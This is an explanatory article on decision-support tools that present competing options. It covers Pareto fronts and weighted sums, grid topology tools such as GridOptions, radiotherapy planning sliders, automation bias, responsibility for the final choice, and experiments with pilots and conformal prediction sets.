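# Competing recommendations from decision-support systems and responsibility for the final choice

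## What does it mean for a decision-support system to offer competing recommendations?

A decision-support system is software that informs or advises a person making a decision. Such software grew out of research on organisational decision-making in the late 1950s and the 1960s, and decision support had become a separate research field by the mid-1970s. In 1987, Texas Instruments completed an early commercial system that helped United Airlines manage ground operations at its airports, beginning with Chicago O'Hare. Grid controllers, physicians, pilots and military planners now use such systems, as does anyone who drives with a route planner.

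Some of these tools give more than one answer. Google Maps shows the fastest route and, if it is different, the most fuel-efficient one. According to Google's announcement of the feature's European launch, users see the difference in fuel use and travel time, then choose a route. Google's developer documentation gives the example of a trip from Hartford, Connecticut, to Providence, Rhode Island. The default route, which doesn't take fuel use into account, covers 139 km in about 90 minutes and burns 11.0 litres. The fuel-efficient route covers 117 km in just under 94 minutes and burns 9.6 litres.

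Suppose a driver takes the fuel-efficient route, finds a road closed and misses her flight. In an obvious sense she chose the route, since she tapped it, but other people had shaped that choice before she touched the screen. She was choosing between only two of a great many routes, and she could not check the estimates. The app may also have favoured one of the two before she looked, since Engadget's *What the leaf icon on Google Maps really means* reports that the preference for fuel-efficient routes is on by default. According to Google's help page, Maps recommends the most efficient route when its arrival time is roughly the same as the fastest route's, and somebody at Google had to decide how many minutes count as "roughly the same".

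The operator is the person who uses the tool and makes the final choice, such as the driver here or a grid controller, physician, pilot or officer in other cases. An option is an action or plan that the tool shows. A criterion is a measure for comparing options, such as cost, safety margin or time. A recommendation is an option that the tool marks as advisable, either outright ("take this route") or by a stated criterion ("this route uses the least fuel"). A tool can therefore show options without recommending any, and it can recommend several at once if it marks each as best by a different criterion.

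The same pattern appears where much more is at stake than a flight. In *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*, Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues (2025) describe decisions in power grids, railways and air traffic as trade-offs between conflicting objectives under tight time limits. One of their examples is GridOptions, which they call the first AI-based decision-support tool in the control room of a transmission system operator, a company that runs a high-voltage grid. GridOptions gives the controller evidence for and against a range of options, whereas a more conventional tool would issue one recommendation to accept or reject.

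### Two kinds of competition

Recommendations can compete because they are based on different criteria or because their sources conflict on the facts. The two cases look alike on a screen but call for different kinds of judgement.

The two recommendations for the Hartford trip use different criteria. "This route is the quickest" and "this route uses the least fuel" can both be true, and better traffic data need not make either of them false. Neither route is better on both criteria. Engineers say that such options lie on the Pareto front, the set of options that nobody can improve on one criterion without making them worse on another. The choice depends on how much the driver values time relative to fuel. The default route saves 219 seconds and uses 1.45 litres more fuel, or about 24 litres for each hour saved. A driver who would give up more than 24 litres to save an hour should take the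 default route, and one who would give up less should take the other. Measuring the road cannot settle how much fuel an hour is worth. That is a value judgement, and two well-informed drivers can make it differently without either being mistaken.

Suppose a hospital's image-analysis software marks a shadow on a chest scan as a tumour, while the radiologist reads it as an old scar. These are answers to the same question, so they can't both be right, and both may be wrong. The physician in charge needs to judge how reliable each reading is, not which one she values more. That depends on how often the software and the radiologist have each been right on scans like this one, and on what information each had. For example, the radiologist may have looked at a scan from five years ago that was never entered into the software.

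One way to tell whether competing recommendations differ over facts or criteria is to imagine that every figure and finding on the screen is correct. If the operator would still have to choose between the recommendations, they differ over criteria.

Real cases usually contain some of each. Google advises developers to use fuel figures like those in the Hartford example only to compare routes, not as estimates for a particular vehicle. The figures depend on average consumption in the region, the steepness of hills, stop-and-go traffic, the type of road and the type of engine, which Maps assumes is petrol if the user has never entered one. Diesel cars generally have their greatest relative advantage on the highway, so for a diesel driver who has never entered an engine type, the route that Maps marks as most efficient may not be the most efficient one. She believes she is weighing time against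 fuel, but part of her problem is whether to trust the fuel figure.

Two recommendations can also seem to contradict each other when they are based on different criteria. Maps considers fuel efficiency in choosing the "best" route only when the fuel preference is on, so two passengers in the same car with different settings could get different routes. Each recommendation may be right by its own criterion, but the passengers could argue about the traffic for a long time before comparing settings.

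Choosing between recommendations that disagree about facts usually also involves values. After weighing the reliability of the software against that of the radiologist, the physician may put the chance of a tumour at 10 per cent. Whether that is enough to order a biopsy depends on how bad a missed tumour is compared with a needless procedure. If she counts the missed tumour as nineteen times worse, a biopsy makes sense at any chance above 5 per cent. The threshold rises to 20 per cent if she counts it as only four times worse, and she should then wait.

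### Levels of automation

How much the operator has left to decide depends on how much the computer has already done. The best-known scale for this has ten levels and comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a report on remotely operated underwater machines. The table paraphrases the first eight levels from an air traffic control version on SKYbrary, an aviation-safety library.

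| Level | What the computer does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | Does the whole task |
| 2 | Offers many ways to do the task | Chooses among them |
| 3 | Puts those ways in order of priority | Chooses, with the ranking in view |
| 4 | Recommends a single way | Follows it or does something else |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation once the person agrees | Approves or refuses |
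| 6 | Carries out its recommendation after a set time | Vetoes it in time or lets it run |
| 7 | Chooses and acts, then reports | Learns what happened |
| 8 | Chooses and acts, and reports on request | Has to ask |

At the top of the scale, the computer acts entirely on its own. Versions of the scale differ in their wording, which at level 3 changes which options the operator sees. In the table, the computer ranks the options at level 3, so the operator can still see the lowest-ranked one. In the wording that researchers reproduce more often, level 2 offers the complete set of options and level 3 narrows it to a few, so the operator never sees the rest.

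A single tool offers competing recommendations only at levels 2 and 3. From level 4 upwards the tool selects one option, so any competing recommendation has to come from elsewhere, such as a colleague, an instrument or a second tool. At level 5 nothing happens until the operator agrees, but at level 6 the action goes ahead unless she objects, so an operator who is distracted for a minute has in effect consented. SKYbrary places the decision-support tools that are appearing at controllers' workstations at levels 2 to 5, where a person still has to act.

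A single number for a system's level of automation, however, does not show how that level varies within a task. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) offers a framework for deciding which functions to automate and how far. It divides a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding on an action and carrying the action out. Each stage can have its own level of automation. A route planner gathers traffic reports and estimates travel times without the driver's help, offers her a choice of routes and, in an ordinary car, leaves all the driving to her. She is free to choose a route, but her choice depends on the first two stages, which she cannot inspect.

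Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, goes further and rejects the single scale from human control to computer control, on which every gain in automation takes some control away from the person. He proposes two separate axes, so that a design can score high on both, and he quotes Sheridan's own remark from 2000 that people had taken the level descriptions "more seriously than were expected". Tools that offer competing options support his point. A program that simulates thousands of switching plans and shows a controller the best five automates far more than one that applies a fixed rule and prints a single instruction, yet it also leaves her more to decide. Shneiderman is less convincing in claiming that the four-stage model of Parasuraman and colleagues still has full automation as its underlying goal. They present it as a way to choose how much to automate, and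 it allows for choosing very little.

### Automation bias

Leaving the choice to a person protects against the tool's errors only if the person is willing and able to notice them. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice without enough checking, even against contrary evidence. Researchers distinguish two kinds of resulting error. An error of commission is acting on wrong advice, as when a driver follows the planner past a "road closed" sign. An error of omission is missing something because the machine gave no warning, as when the driver doesn't notice the closure because the map shows a clear road. A related term, automation complacency, refers to poor monitoring of a system that the operator assumes is working well.

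If image-analysis software has a better record than the radiologist on a certain type of scan, a physician who usually sides with the software is being sensible. An operator shows bias by following a tool's advice without checking it, even if the advice turns out to be right.

The concept fits most easily where there is one piece of advice and some evidence against it. When the same tool offers several options, it is less clear what would count as following the machine, since the machine offered every option on the list. An operator may still lean towards whichever option the tool has marked. She may also make a careful value judgement between the options but skip the judgement of reliability, never questioning the figures beside them or never asking whether a better plan is missing from the list.

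### Four senses of responsibility

People who ask who was responsible for a bad outcome may mean different things. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart illustrated this with a story about a drunken sea captain that uses "responsible" in several senses. *Hart on Responsibility* explains that he distinguished role responsibility, causal responsibility, liability, and the capacity to be responsible. Recent work on AI has adapted his scheme, and *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023) distinguishes four senses: causal, role, legal and moral.

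Causal responsibility is how much difference a person's action made to the outcome. Role responsibility is the tasks and duties that come with a position. Moral responsibility means being a fitting target of praise or blame. Legal responsibility, or liability, is the legal duty to answer for harm, by compensation or penalty. The Edinburgh Declaration on Responsibility for Responsible AI, which *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022) summarises, puts these as everyday questions: what made this happen, whose duty was it to do something, who is answerable, and who is liable? It adds a fifth question, about how trustworthy a person or organisation is, which concerns character more than any particular outcome.

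The four kinds of responsibility can fall on different parties. For example, a grid controller might see four plans for relieving an overloaded line and choose the one the tool marks as cheapest. That plan depends on a figure for how much current a second line can carry. An engineer at the software supplier knew the figure was out of date but released it anyway to meet a deadline. The second line overheats and disconnects, and a town loses power.

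The controller is causally responsible, since the town would have kept its power if she had picked another plan. The engineer's release also made a difference, and he is morally to blame because he knew what he was doing, while the controller had no way of knowing. The shift supervisor has role responsibility because it is his duty to keep the network secure. He has to restore supply and account for the failure even though he followed every procedure. We can suppose that a rule requires the network company to compensate customers for a blackout whoever was at fault, so the company pays the town's residents.

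The sources disagree about how far other kinds of responsibility depend on causation. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* treats causation as necessary for both moral responsibility and legal liability. *What's my role?* (2024) reports the same general view for moral responsibility, cautioning that causing a harm is not enough to deserve blame for it, but notes that a person can be vicariously responsible without any causal contribution. This seems the better account of the law. An employer may have to pay for an employee's negligence, and the injured party does not usually have to prove that hiring the employee made a difference, even though one could call the hiring a causal contribution.

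*Unravelling Responsibility for AI* also distinguishes between being the author of an outcome and being liable to moral sanction for it, both of which are forms of moral responsibility. The driver who knowingly takes the slower road is the author of her late arrival, but if she was travelling alone and kept nobody waiting, no one may have a complaint against her. Under the paper's scheme, an AI system can have tasks but no moral or legal duties. The tool in the control room helped cause the blackout and performed its task badly, but blaming it would be a mistake. If the engineer had also been blameless, the town might have faced what philosophers call a responsibility gap, a harm for which someone ought to answer but nobody fittingly can.

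These distinctions affect how one reads the common assurance that the human operator of a decision-support system remains responsible. Leyli-abadi and colleagues write that the people who run air traffic, from flight planners to controllers, bear the ultimate responsibility for operational safety. This is plainly right as a description of their role, but it does not mean that a controller deserves blame for a collision she could not have foreseen, or that a court would make her pay damages for it.

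## How does a tool produce options that are each best by a different criterion?

The grid controller in the blackout example had four plans on her screen. A program has to pick those few from what can be millions of possible plans. It can discard many of them without using her priorities, because some other plan is at least as good in every respect. Choosing among the rest requires somebody's priorities, and tools differ in whose priorities they use and when they apply them.

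### Dominance and the Pareto front

In this invented example, a line will be overloaded tomorrow, and a program has found four plans for relieving it. For each plan, the table gives the line's highest loading, as a percentage of its limit, and the number of switching actions the control room must carry out. Lower is better for both. The last three columns give a combined score, explained below.

| Plan | Loading | Switching actions | Score if w = 1 | Score if w = 4.5 | Score if w = 10 |
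|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 5 | 85 | 102.5 | 130 |
| B | 98% | 1 | 99 | 102.5 | 108 |
| C | 99% | 3 | 102 | 112.5 | 129 |
| D | 92% | 4 | 96 | 110 | 132 |

Someone who cares only about these two criteria has no reason to pick C, because B leaves the line less loaded and takes fewer actions. Engineers say that B dominates C. One plan dominates another if it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. In symbols, if f₁ to fₙ are the criteria and lower values are better, plan x dominates plan y when fᵢ(x) ≤ fᵢ(y) for every i and fᵢ(x) < fᵢ(y) for at least one i. The Pareto front is the set of plans that no available plan dominates, here A, B and D. D is on the front because A needs one more action than D, and B and C leave the line more heavily loaded.

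A plan can be on the front without being a good plan. A plan that did nothing and left the line at 140 per cent would be on it, because no other plan needs zero actions. The front also depends on which criteria the designers included. Suppose a crew has to drive to a remote substation to carry out B, while the control room can carry out C by itself. If travel is added as a third criterion, B no longer dominates C.

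### What weighted sums miss

A tool can find plans on the front simply by combining the criteria into a single score and looking for the lowest. Here the score could be the loading plus w for each switching action, where w is the number of percentage points of loading that the controller would accept to avoid one action. A scores lower than B if 80 + 5w is less than 98 + w, which is true when w is below 4.5. Above 4.5, B scores lower. The program can try many values of w and collect the plans that are best for at least one of them.

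Trying different values of w will never produce D, because D needs a w above 12 to beat A and a w below 2 to beat B. D therefore loses at every weight, even though no other plan dominates it. On a graph of loading against number of actions, the straight line from B to A is at 84.5 per cent at four actions. A four-action plan has to lie below that line to win at some weight, and D lies above it, at 92 per cent.

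This matters if the controller has time for at most four actions and wants the line below 95 per cent. Only D meets both conditions, and a program that shows only the plans that win on a weighted sum would leave her thinking that no plan does.

The gap arises because each switching action must be carried out fully or not at all. If the control room could carry out three-quarters of A and one-quarter of B, it would get 84.5 per cent with four actions, and that mixture would dominate D.

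One remedy is to search separately at each level of one criterion. El Manyari, Fuxjäger and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Efficient Multi-Objective Optimisation for Real-World Power Grid Topology Control*, look for the lowest loading at each possible number of switching times and then discard the dominated plans. In the example, this would find B at one action, C at three, D at four and A at five, and then drop C. Choosing the weights more cleverly would still miss D. Lautenbacher, Rajaei and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control*, trained programs on a five-node test grid, picking each new set of weights where they expected the largest improvement, and approximated the front better than a search with random weights did. But their method builds a convex coverage set, the set of solutions that win under some weighting, which by definition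 excludes plans like D.

### Preferences before, after or during the search

If someone sets the weight w before the search starts, a program that uses a weighted sum returns one plan. Ranking the criteria in advance can also produce a single plan. *Advantages and limitations of navigation‐based multicriteria optimization (MCO)* (Howard, Meara and colleagues, 2025) explains that some radiotherapy systems compute one treatment plan from a "wish list" of ranked goals and hard limits. This is quick for the person who receives the plan, but someone has to state a trade-off before seeing the options. A controller who sets w at 4 gets plan A and never learns that a single action could have kept the line just within its limit.

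Alternatively, the tool can compute a range of plans first and ask for preferences afterwards. The controller can then compare A and B and decide whether 18 percentage points of loading are worth four more switching actions tomorrow, without having to put a number on the value of each action. But this approach takes much more computation and gives her much more to read.

Users can also express preferences during the search. Gardner, Preuschoff and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback-Driven Topology Optimization in Transmission Grids*, built a prototype in which the user reviews a plan, locks the parts she accepts, edits or forbids others and runs the program again. They tried it on a test grid modelled on the German network as planners expect it to look in 2037. Over a 12-hour window, the program's first plan called for 76 switching actions, which they did not expect controllers to accept. From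 the sixth hour the plan kept alternating between two arrangements of the grid. They held each arrangement fixed in turn, found that the result was at most 0.5 per cent worse, and kept the better one. After more changes of this kind, the plan needed only 10 actions and scored 0.2 per cent worse on the program's measure, which mainly reflects cost. The program could not have found this plan in its original set of possibilities, because the plan included an arrangement they had edited by hand. This was a single demonstration by the prototype's designers, and it does not show how much working controllers would gain.

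Interactive tools suit grids because much of what controllers care about is hard to put into an equation. Gardner and colleagues list the availability of maintenance staff, the order in which switches have to move and the effort of checking an unfamiliar arrangement.

Even when a tool leaves the choice until after the search, its designers' earlier choices shape the options. In one version of the method of El Manyari and colleagues, a learning program proposes an arrangement for each hour, and the tool builds its range of plans from these proposals. The team trained the program with fixed weights of 0.7 for how long an arrangement stays secure and 0.15 for each of two measures of loading. The controller can choose freely among the plans, but the program selected their parts using the team's weights.

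### GridOptions step by step

TenneT, the Dutch transmission system operator, built GridOptions for a part of its 110 kV grid where cheap land has attracted many solar parks and the lines have little spare capacity. *GridOptions Tool* (Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, 2024) describes the first version, which covers nine substations. In a substation, lines connect to metal bars called busbars, and a switch called a busbar coupler joins one bar to another. Opening the coupler splits the substation electrically, which changes the paths current takes through the grid. This costs far less than redispatch, in which the operator pays power stations to change their output.

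An arrangement of the grid is a topology, and a strategy specifies one topology for each hour of the next day. Controllers check the next day's grid the evening before and can wait about an hour for an answer. The tool compares strategies on five criteria:

- loading with the whole grid in service
- loading after the loss of any single element, which engineers call the N-1 case
- the number of times at which switching takes place
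- the number of open couplers
- the amount of switching between one topology and the next.

The program first calculates the flows for every permitted topology at every hour, both for the intact grid and for each possible failure. It uses the DC approximation, a simplified model of power flow, to do this fast enough. The designers have already limited the permitted topologies to those with at most three open couplers and excluded any in which a single failure would cut off part of the grid.

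There are still too many topologies to combine into strategies, so a filter that the team calls "Tetris selection" keeps those that stay within security limits for long stretches. It first selects the topology with the longest stretch, then repeatedly adds one for whichever hour has the fewest selected topologies, until each hour has enough.

Next, the program treats the day as a route-planning problem. Every topology at every hour is a point on a map, and the distance from one point to the next is a weighted sum of the criteria. Keeping the same topology avoids switching but may mean higher loading. For a given set of weights, Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard route-finding method, finds the shortest path through the day. The program draws many sets of weights at random and keeps several of the best strategies for each. It also adds every strategy that uses one topology all day.

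Viebahn and colleagues acknowledge that random sampling is optimal only in the limit of a large number of samples. For plans like D, even an unlimited number would not be enough if the program kept only the best plan each time. A program that saved the best two would find D in the invented example, because D comes second when w is 1. This is not guaranteed to work for every such plan, since one far above the line may never rank near the top.

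The program now has more strategies than a controller could read or the full power-flow software could check in time. It clusters strategies that use the same set of topologies, whatever the timing, and then groups the clusters by the substations they affect. From each group it takes the best strategy on each criterion, the best on average and a few with the least frequent switching. With four or five groups, this leaves about 20 to 30 strategies. Grouping by substation means the shortlist contains strategies that differ physically as well as in their scores. This is useful if a controller has information about one substation that the program lacks.

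Only these strategies go through the more accurate AC model, in the commercial software that TenneT uses for operations. The controller then sees a table that shows, for each strategy and hour, the highest loading with the grid intact and after a failure, the number of substations to change and the number of open couplers. Yellow and red mark values beyond warning thresholds. She can sort and filter the strategies, open the detailed results for any hour and see which switches would change. The table also includes the strategy that keeps all couplers closed, which controllers prefer when it is feasible.

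Viebahn and colleagues, who developed the tool, report that relatively simple strategies often reduce the loading of congested lines by 10 to 20 per cent. They also report a significant improvement over the strategies that controllers usually consider. The 10 to 20 per cent figure is an early result, because they left the detailed analysis over many congested days to a separate article.

In the first deployment, TenneT gave the controllers a fixed shortlist of strategies instead of running this whole procedure every evening. The calculations could take unacceptably long, and a new set of strategies each day could overload the controllers, who need to understand an unfamiliar strategy thoroughly before using it. The search runs offline on a large number of past days, and the team updates the list perhaps once a month after going through new strategies with the controllers. Each evening the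 software recalculates only how the listed strategies would perform the next day, including the loading figures. Because these strategies were chosen for doing well on earlier days, the list may omit a better one for the next day.

### The complete front for one day

Nobody can tell how much a shortlist leaves out without knowing the whole Pareto front. *Exact and Evolutionary Algorithms for Sequential Multi-Objective Transmission Topology Planning* (Groeneveld, Muñoz and colleagues, 2026) computes the whole front for one heavily congested day on part of the Dutch grid, using four criteria: the worst N-1 loading, the largest number of open couplers at any time, the number of topology changes, and the number of hours spent outside the normal arrangement, in which every coupler is closed.

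At each hour the program could choose among roughly 20,000 to 39,000 topologies, too many to list every 24-hour sequence. The researchers divided the day into blocks of consecutive hours with the same topology. They also limited the number of topology changes and open couplers, which allowed the program to go through every division of the day and find the lowest loading for each. This took less than three minutes, after substantial power-flow calculations had been done in advance.

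They found 163,807,652 Pareto-optimal strategies but only 83 distinct trade-offs, an average of about two million strategies per trade-off. There are so many strategies because each one's loading figure comes from its worst hour. In quieter hours, many topologies stay below that figure, and swapping one for another may change none of the four criteria. A controller could reasonably look through 83 trade-offs. But a tool that shows one strategy for each may have to pick it from millions that tie on all four criteria, and those strategies could still differ in something the controller cares about, such as which substation they disturb.

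For comparison, the researchers also built a faster evolutionary algorithm, which improves a population of strategies by mixing and randomly altering them. Even its best configuration found only 9 of the 83 trade-offs on the front. None of its strategies brought the N-1 loading below 100 per cent, although the exact method found some that did so with a single change of topology. A controller who saw only the evolutionary algorithm's options might conclude that switching could not remove the overloads, and so pay for redispatch she didn't need.

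"Exact" here means exact for this model and within these limits. The study covers one day, chosen because it was unusually congested, and treats the forecasts as certain. It uses the DC approximation throughout, so a loading below 100 per cent does not show that voltages would stay within limits or the grid would remain stable. The method also can't handle one criterion that GridOptions uses, the amount of switching between successive topologies. The researchers did not compare the two tools directly, so nobody yet knows how many of the 83 trade-offs GridOptions would have found.

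### Tests at other grid companies

*Transmission Topology Optimization Using Accelerated MapElites* (Westerbeck, Hilfrich and Witthaut, 2026) describes a tool from Elia Group that planners at two European transmission system operators are evaluating. Planners in Germany typically spend about 45 minutes on this stage by hand, and those in Belgium aim for less than 30. The tool finishes in under 15 minutes, which leaves planners time to examine its proposals.

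It avoids the problem with plan D by sorting candidates into 552 cells according to how many lines they disconnect, how many substations they split and how many connections they move. A candidate competes only with others in its cell, so a plan with a moderate overload is kept if no plan with the same amount of switching does better. Within each cell, candidates are compared by a score that uses weights chosen by the designers. On one grid, the score is the total overload in megawatts, plus 50 for each line that a single failure would overload and 200 for each line that is already overloaded with everything in service.

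Two plans on a front can differ so little that, when the figures are uncertain, the trade-off between them may not be real. On the second grid, the best plan reduced the overload from 2,637 to 905 MW by disconnecting two lines and splitting two substations. Another plan reached 918 MW with the two disconnections alone. Neither plan dominates the other, but the 13 MW difference barely exceeds typical forecast errors, and Westerbeck and colleagues expect controllers to prefer the simpler plan.

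In the same case, only 16.9 per cent of the candidates that looked promising under the DC approximation passed the full AC check. For many of the others, the full calculation failed to reach a solution, and about a quarter made the overloads worse or overloaded more lines. This test covered a single hour on a different grid, so the percentage does not carry over to the Dutch study, but the result is a good reason not to count all 163 million strategies there as usable.

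### Sliders in radiotherapy planning

In radiotherapy, the competing criteria are the dose to the tumour and the doses to the healthy organs around it. *Multi-criteria optimization methods in radiation therapy planning* (2013) describes ordinary planning for a difficult case as several rounds in which the physician states what she wants and a planner tries to produce it. She sees one more plan each round and may not know whether a better one exists.

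Trade-off navigation replaces some of these rounds with sliders. The software computes a set of Pareto-optimal plans in advance, and the user moves along the front by improving one criterion and watching how the others change. In an early comparison with ordinary planning, *Improved Planning Time and Plan Quality Through Multicriteria Optimization for Intensity-Modulated Radiotherapy* (Craft, Hong and colleagues, 2011) reported faster planning and better plans for ten patients, five with glioblastoma (a brain cancer) and five with pancreatic cancer. *Multicriteria optimization enables less experienced planners* (Kierkels, Visser and colleagues, 2015) tested the method with novices. In a blind comparison, two expert oncologists rated the novices' plans for twenty head and neck patients against conventional ones.

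In a more recent and more critical test, Howard and colleagues replanned the treatment of ten patients with throat cancer, trying to spare the muscles used in swallowing. The commercial software they used computes 3N + 1 plans for N chosen criteria. Each criterion has a slider, and moving one immediately updates the dose picture and the range left on the others. The user can also lock a slider, for instance to keep the dose to the spinal cord below its limit while adjusting the rest. The sliders move smoothly because the software averages the doses of the computed plans to fill in the positions between them. Switches can't be averaged this way, so a grid controller has to jump from one plan to another.

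Average doses to the two groups of swallowing muscles fell by 2.0 and 3.4 gray (the unit of absorbed radiation), and the dose to the larynx fell by 3.9 gray. In exchange, the radiation was less uniform and followed the shape of the target less closely. Three of the ten plans fell slightly short of the coverage goal for the low-dose target area, which all the original plans had met. No oncologist reviewed the new plans, and the study did not follow patients to see whether they swallowed better.

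An averaged plan also has to be converted into one that the machine can deliver. Most doses changed little in this conversion, but one patient's maximum dose near the spinal cord rose by 1.8 gray, which put it over the permitted limit, and the team had to plan again.

Howard and colleagues also computed the collection ten times for the same patient, with identical settings. In seven runs the software showed that the dose goal for the upper swallowing muscles was achievable within the main limits, and in three that it was not. They suspect that the random element in the optimisation program caused the difference. A physician who got one of those three runs would have given up on a goal that another run showed to be achievable, and she could not have seen this from the sliders.

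Computing and exploring the plans also took 40 minutes on average, which Howard and colleagues consider too long to do for every patient. Computation is becoming much faster in radiosurgery, which treats small targets with very precise beams. *A parallel algorithm for generating Pareto‐optimal radiosurgery treatment plans* reports computing 441 plans in less than two minutes, one for each combination of two sliders with 21 positions each.

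The position of a patient's plan on the front also depends on who moves the sliders. In *Multicriteria plan optimization in the hands of physicians* (2017), Müller, Shih and colleagues gave the sliders to physicians for 12 brain tumour and 10 prostate patients. Howard and colleagues cite this work and a later study as showing that, in prostate cancer, oncologists accepted less complete coverage of the target than physicists or planning specialists did, in order to protect the rectum. But oncologists don't all want the same plan. In another study cited by Howard and colleagues, on head and neck plans, oncologists agreed with one another about plan quality no better than they agreed with physicists.

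## Do people decide better with one recommendation or with several?

If a program finds 83 trade-offs for a power grid, its designer must decide how many to show the operator. A single recommendation is quick to read but gives the operator nothing to compare it with. Several options are more likely to include the right one, but the operator may pick a wrong one. Few experiments directly compare showing one recommendation with showing several. Most compare a list with no help, or one kind of list with another, and they mainly use tasks with one right answer.

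### A poor suggestion in the cockpit

Airline crews often have to change their route in the air to avoid a storm. Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, gave 30 airline pilots a computer tool for this task. The pilots had an average of 9,300 hours of commercial flying. Ten pilots used each version of the tool:

- **Sketching:** the pilot drew a route on a map, and the program worked out fuel, arrival time and altitudes.
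- **On request:** the pilot could also set limits on turbulence and rain and ask for the shortest route within them.
- **Automatic:** the program also proposed a route as soon as it detected a problem, before the pilot asked for one.

Every pilot worked through the same four cases. In the third, a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio ran into thunderstorms scattered over a wide area. The researchers picked this case because the automatic suggestion was poor. The program treated the weather forecast as certain, so it suggested flying east through a gap between two severe storms that might merge. Four of the ten pilots in the automatic group chose this route, compared with three in the on-request group and one in the sketching group.

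Layton and colleagues report no significance test for that difference, and it could easily be due to chance. If the version had no effect, two such groups would differ by at least as much as one against four about 30 per cent of the time.

Nine of the ten pilots in the automatic group worked out more than one kind of route, compared with five in the sketching group and three in the on-request group, so they were not accepting the suggestion blindly. Several of them plotted the better western route but rejected it solely because it had moderate turbulence at some altitudes towards the end. They then went back to the recommended eastern route without considering that the forecast for the gap might be wrong, so they examined the alternative more critically than the recommendation. One of them said afterwards that he would prefer the western route to the one he had just selected.

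The computed routes helped in other cases. On a flight from Oakland to Joliet, going north around a storm gave the aircraft a tailwind and going south gave it a headwind. Four of the ten sketching pilots went south, which took about eight minutes longer and used 3 per cent more fuel. Three pilots in that group had not looked at the map of winds. Of the 20 pilots who could get a route from the program, 19 went north.

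Smith and colleagues (1997), in *Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems*, report on the 30 pilots together with 27 airline dispatchers, who plan and monitor flights from the ground. They conclude that a suggestion shown early affects how people assess the situation as well as which plan they choose. If so, an operator who reads the recommendation first is less likely to notice its errors than one who has already formed her own view.

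Layton and colleagues suggested that the computer could instead show the best route of each kind, such as one north of the storm and one south. Pilots would then have to look at the weather to choose between them. GridOptions does something similar when it groups its strategies by the substations they affect. But Layton's team had not tested the idea, and they warned that pilots might fixate on the routes shown and miss a better one.

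In *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task*, Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) varied how many options a computer recommended. Eighteen people matched enemy targets with friendly units, helped by a fuller list of possible pairings, a short list or a single best pairing. In another condition, the computer organised the information but recommended nothing. When the tool was usually right, its occasional errors reduced accuracy more with all three kinds of recommendation than with organised information alone. Recommending several options gives people little protection if the same mistake affects all of them.

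### How a tool builds a prediction set

A fixed-length list has the weakness of showing three answers regardless of how certain the prediction is. A prediction set varies in length because it contains every answer that the tool cannot rule out at an error rate chosen in advance. The usual method for building one is conformal prediction, which works with any model that scores each possible answer.

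Suppose a hospital wants its image-analysis software to show a set of diagnoses that includes the correct one on at least 80 per cent of scans. The hospital takes nine earlier scans with known diagnoses and looks up the probability the software gave to the correct diagnosis, which was 95, 90, 85, 80, 70, 60, 45, 30 and 10 per cent. Subtracting each figure from 100 gives error scores of 5, 10, 15, 20, 30, 40, 55, 70 and 90, with higher scores where the software did worse.

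To set the threshold, the hospital ranks the error scores of its n earlier cases from smallest to largest. For an error rate of α, the threshold is the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Here that position is 10 × 0.8 = 8, and the eighth score is 70. For a new scan, the set contains every diagnosis with an error score below 70, that is, every diagnosis the software gives a probability above 30 per cent. For an error rate of 10 per cent, the threshold would be the ninth score, 90, and the set would contain every diagnosis with a probability above 10 per cent.

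| | Scan 1 | Scan 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Old scar | 48% | 7% |
| Tumour | 35% | 88% |
| Infection | 12% | 3% |
| Nothing abnormal | 5% | 2% |
| **Set at 20% error rate** | scar, tumour | tumour |
| **Set at 10% error rate** | scar, tumour, infection | tumour |

The method works because the new scan is of the same kind as the nine earlier ones. If we rank its error score for the correct diagnosis together with the nine earlier scores, it is equally likely to land in any of the ten positions. In eight of those positions, the score is below the threshold of 70, so the set contains the correct diagnosis. This holds even if the software's percentages are badly wrong, though a poor model needs longer sets to meet the error rate.

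The guarantee is an average over all scans. Suppose nine scans in ten are of a common type and the rest are of a rare type. If the sets contain the right diagnosis for 84 per cent of the common scans but only 44 per cent of the rare ones, the average is still 80 per cent. Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, warn that the guarantee may not hold for particular groups of cases, such as those with large sets.

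The set may also leave out what the physician most needs to know. In the earlier biopsy example, her decision depended on the chance of a tumour, which she can't learn from the set "scar or tumour". *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) argues that the best way for a person to use such a set is underdefined. The physician might treat the diagnoses as equally likely, or use the list to decide what to examine more closely, and she can't determine from the error rate which she should do.

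### What happens when people get prediction sets

Cresswell and colleagues ran an online experiment with 450 paid participants and three tasks: naming everyday objects photographed from awkward angles and shown for 0.22 seconds, identifying the emotion in a Reddit comment, and saying what type of thing a name in a Wikipedia sentence referred to. For each task, 50 people had no help, 50 saw a model's top three answers, and 50 saw a conformal set. The researchers calibrated the sets to contain the right answer about as often as the top-three lists did. They told participants how often that was and let them choose an answer that wasn't listed.

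People with conformal sets were more accurate than people with top-three lists on all three tasks. People with top-three lists were more accurate than people with no help on two tasks, but the difference on the object task was not statistically significant. Conformal sets were shorter than the fixed lists, averaging 1.7 to 2.5 answers depending on the task, and people could judge the model's uncertainty from their length. The experiment does not separate the effects of these two advantages.

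No participant in this experiment saw a single recommendation every time, but many conformal sets contained only one answer, and the sets helped most in those cases. Some of the evidence for prediction sets is therefore also evidence for giving one recommendation when the tool is confident.

By a rough comparison, participants would have scored higher on two of the three tasks if they had always accepted the model's top answer. On the emotion task, people with conformal sets were right 59.1 per cent of the time, while the model's top answer was right 67.2 per cent of the time. The model alone also did better on the name task. On the object task, people beat the model even without help.

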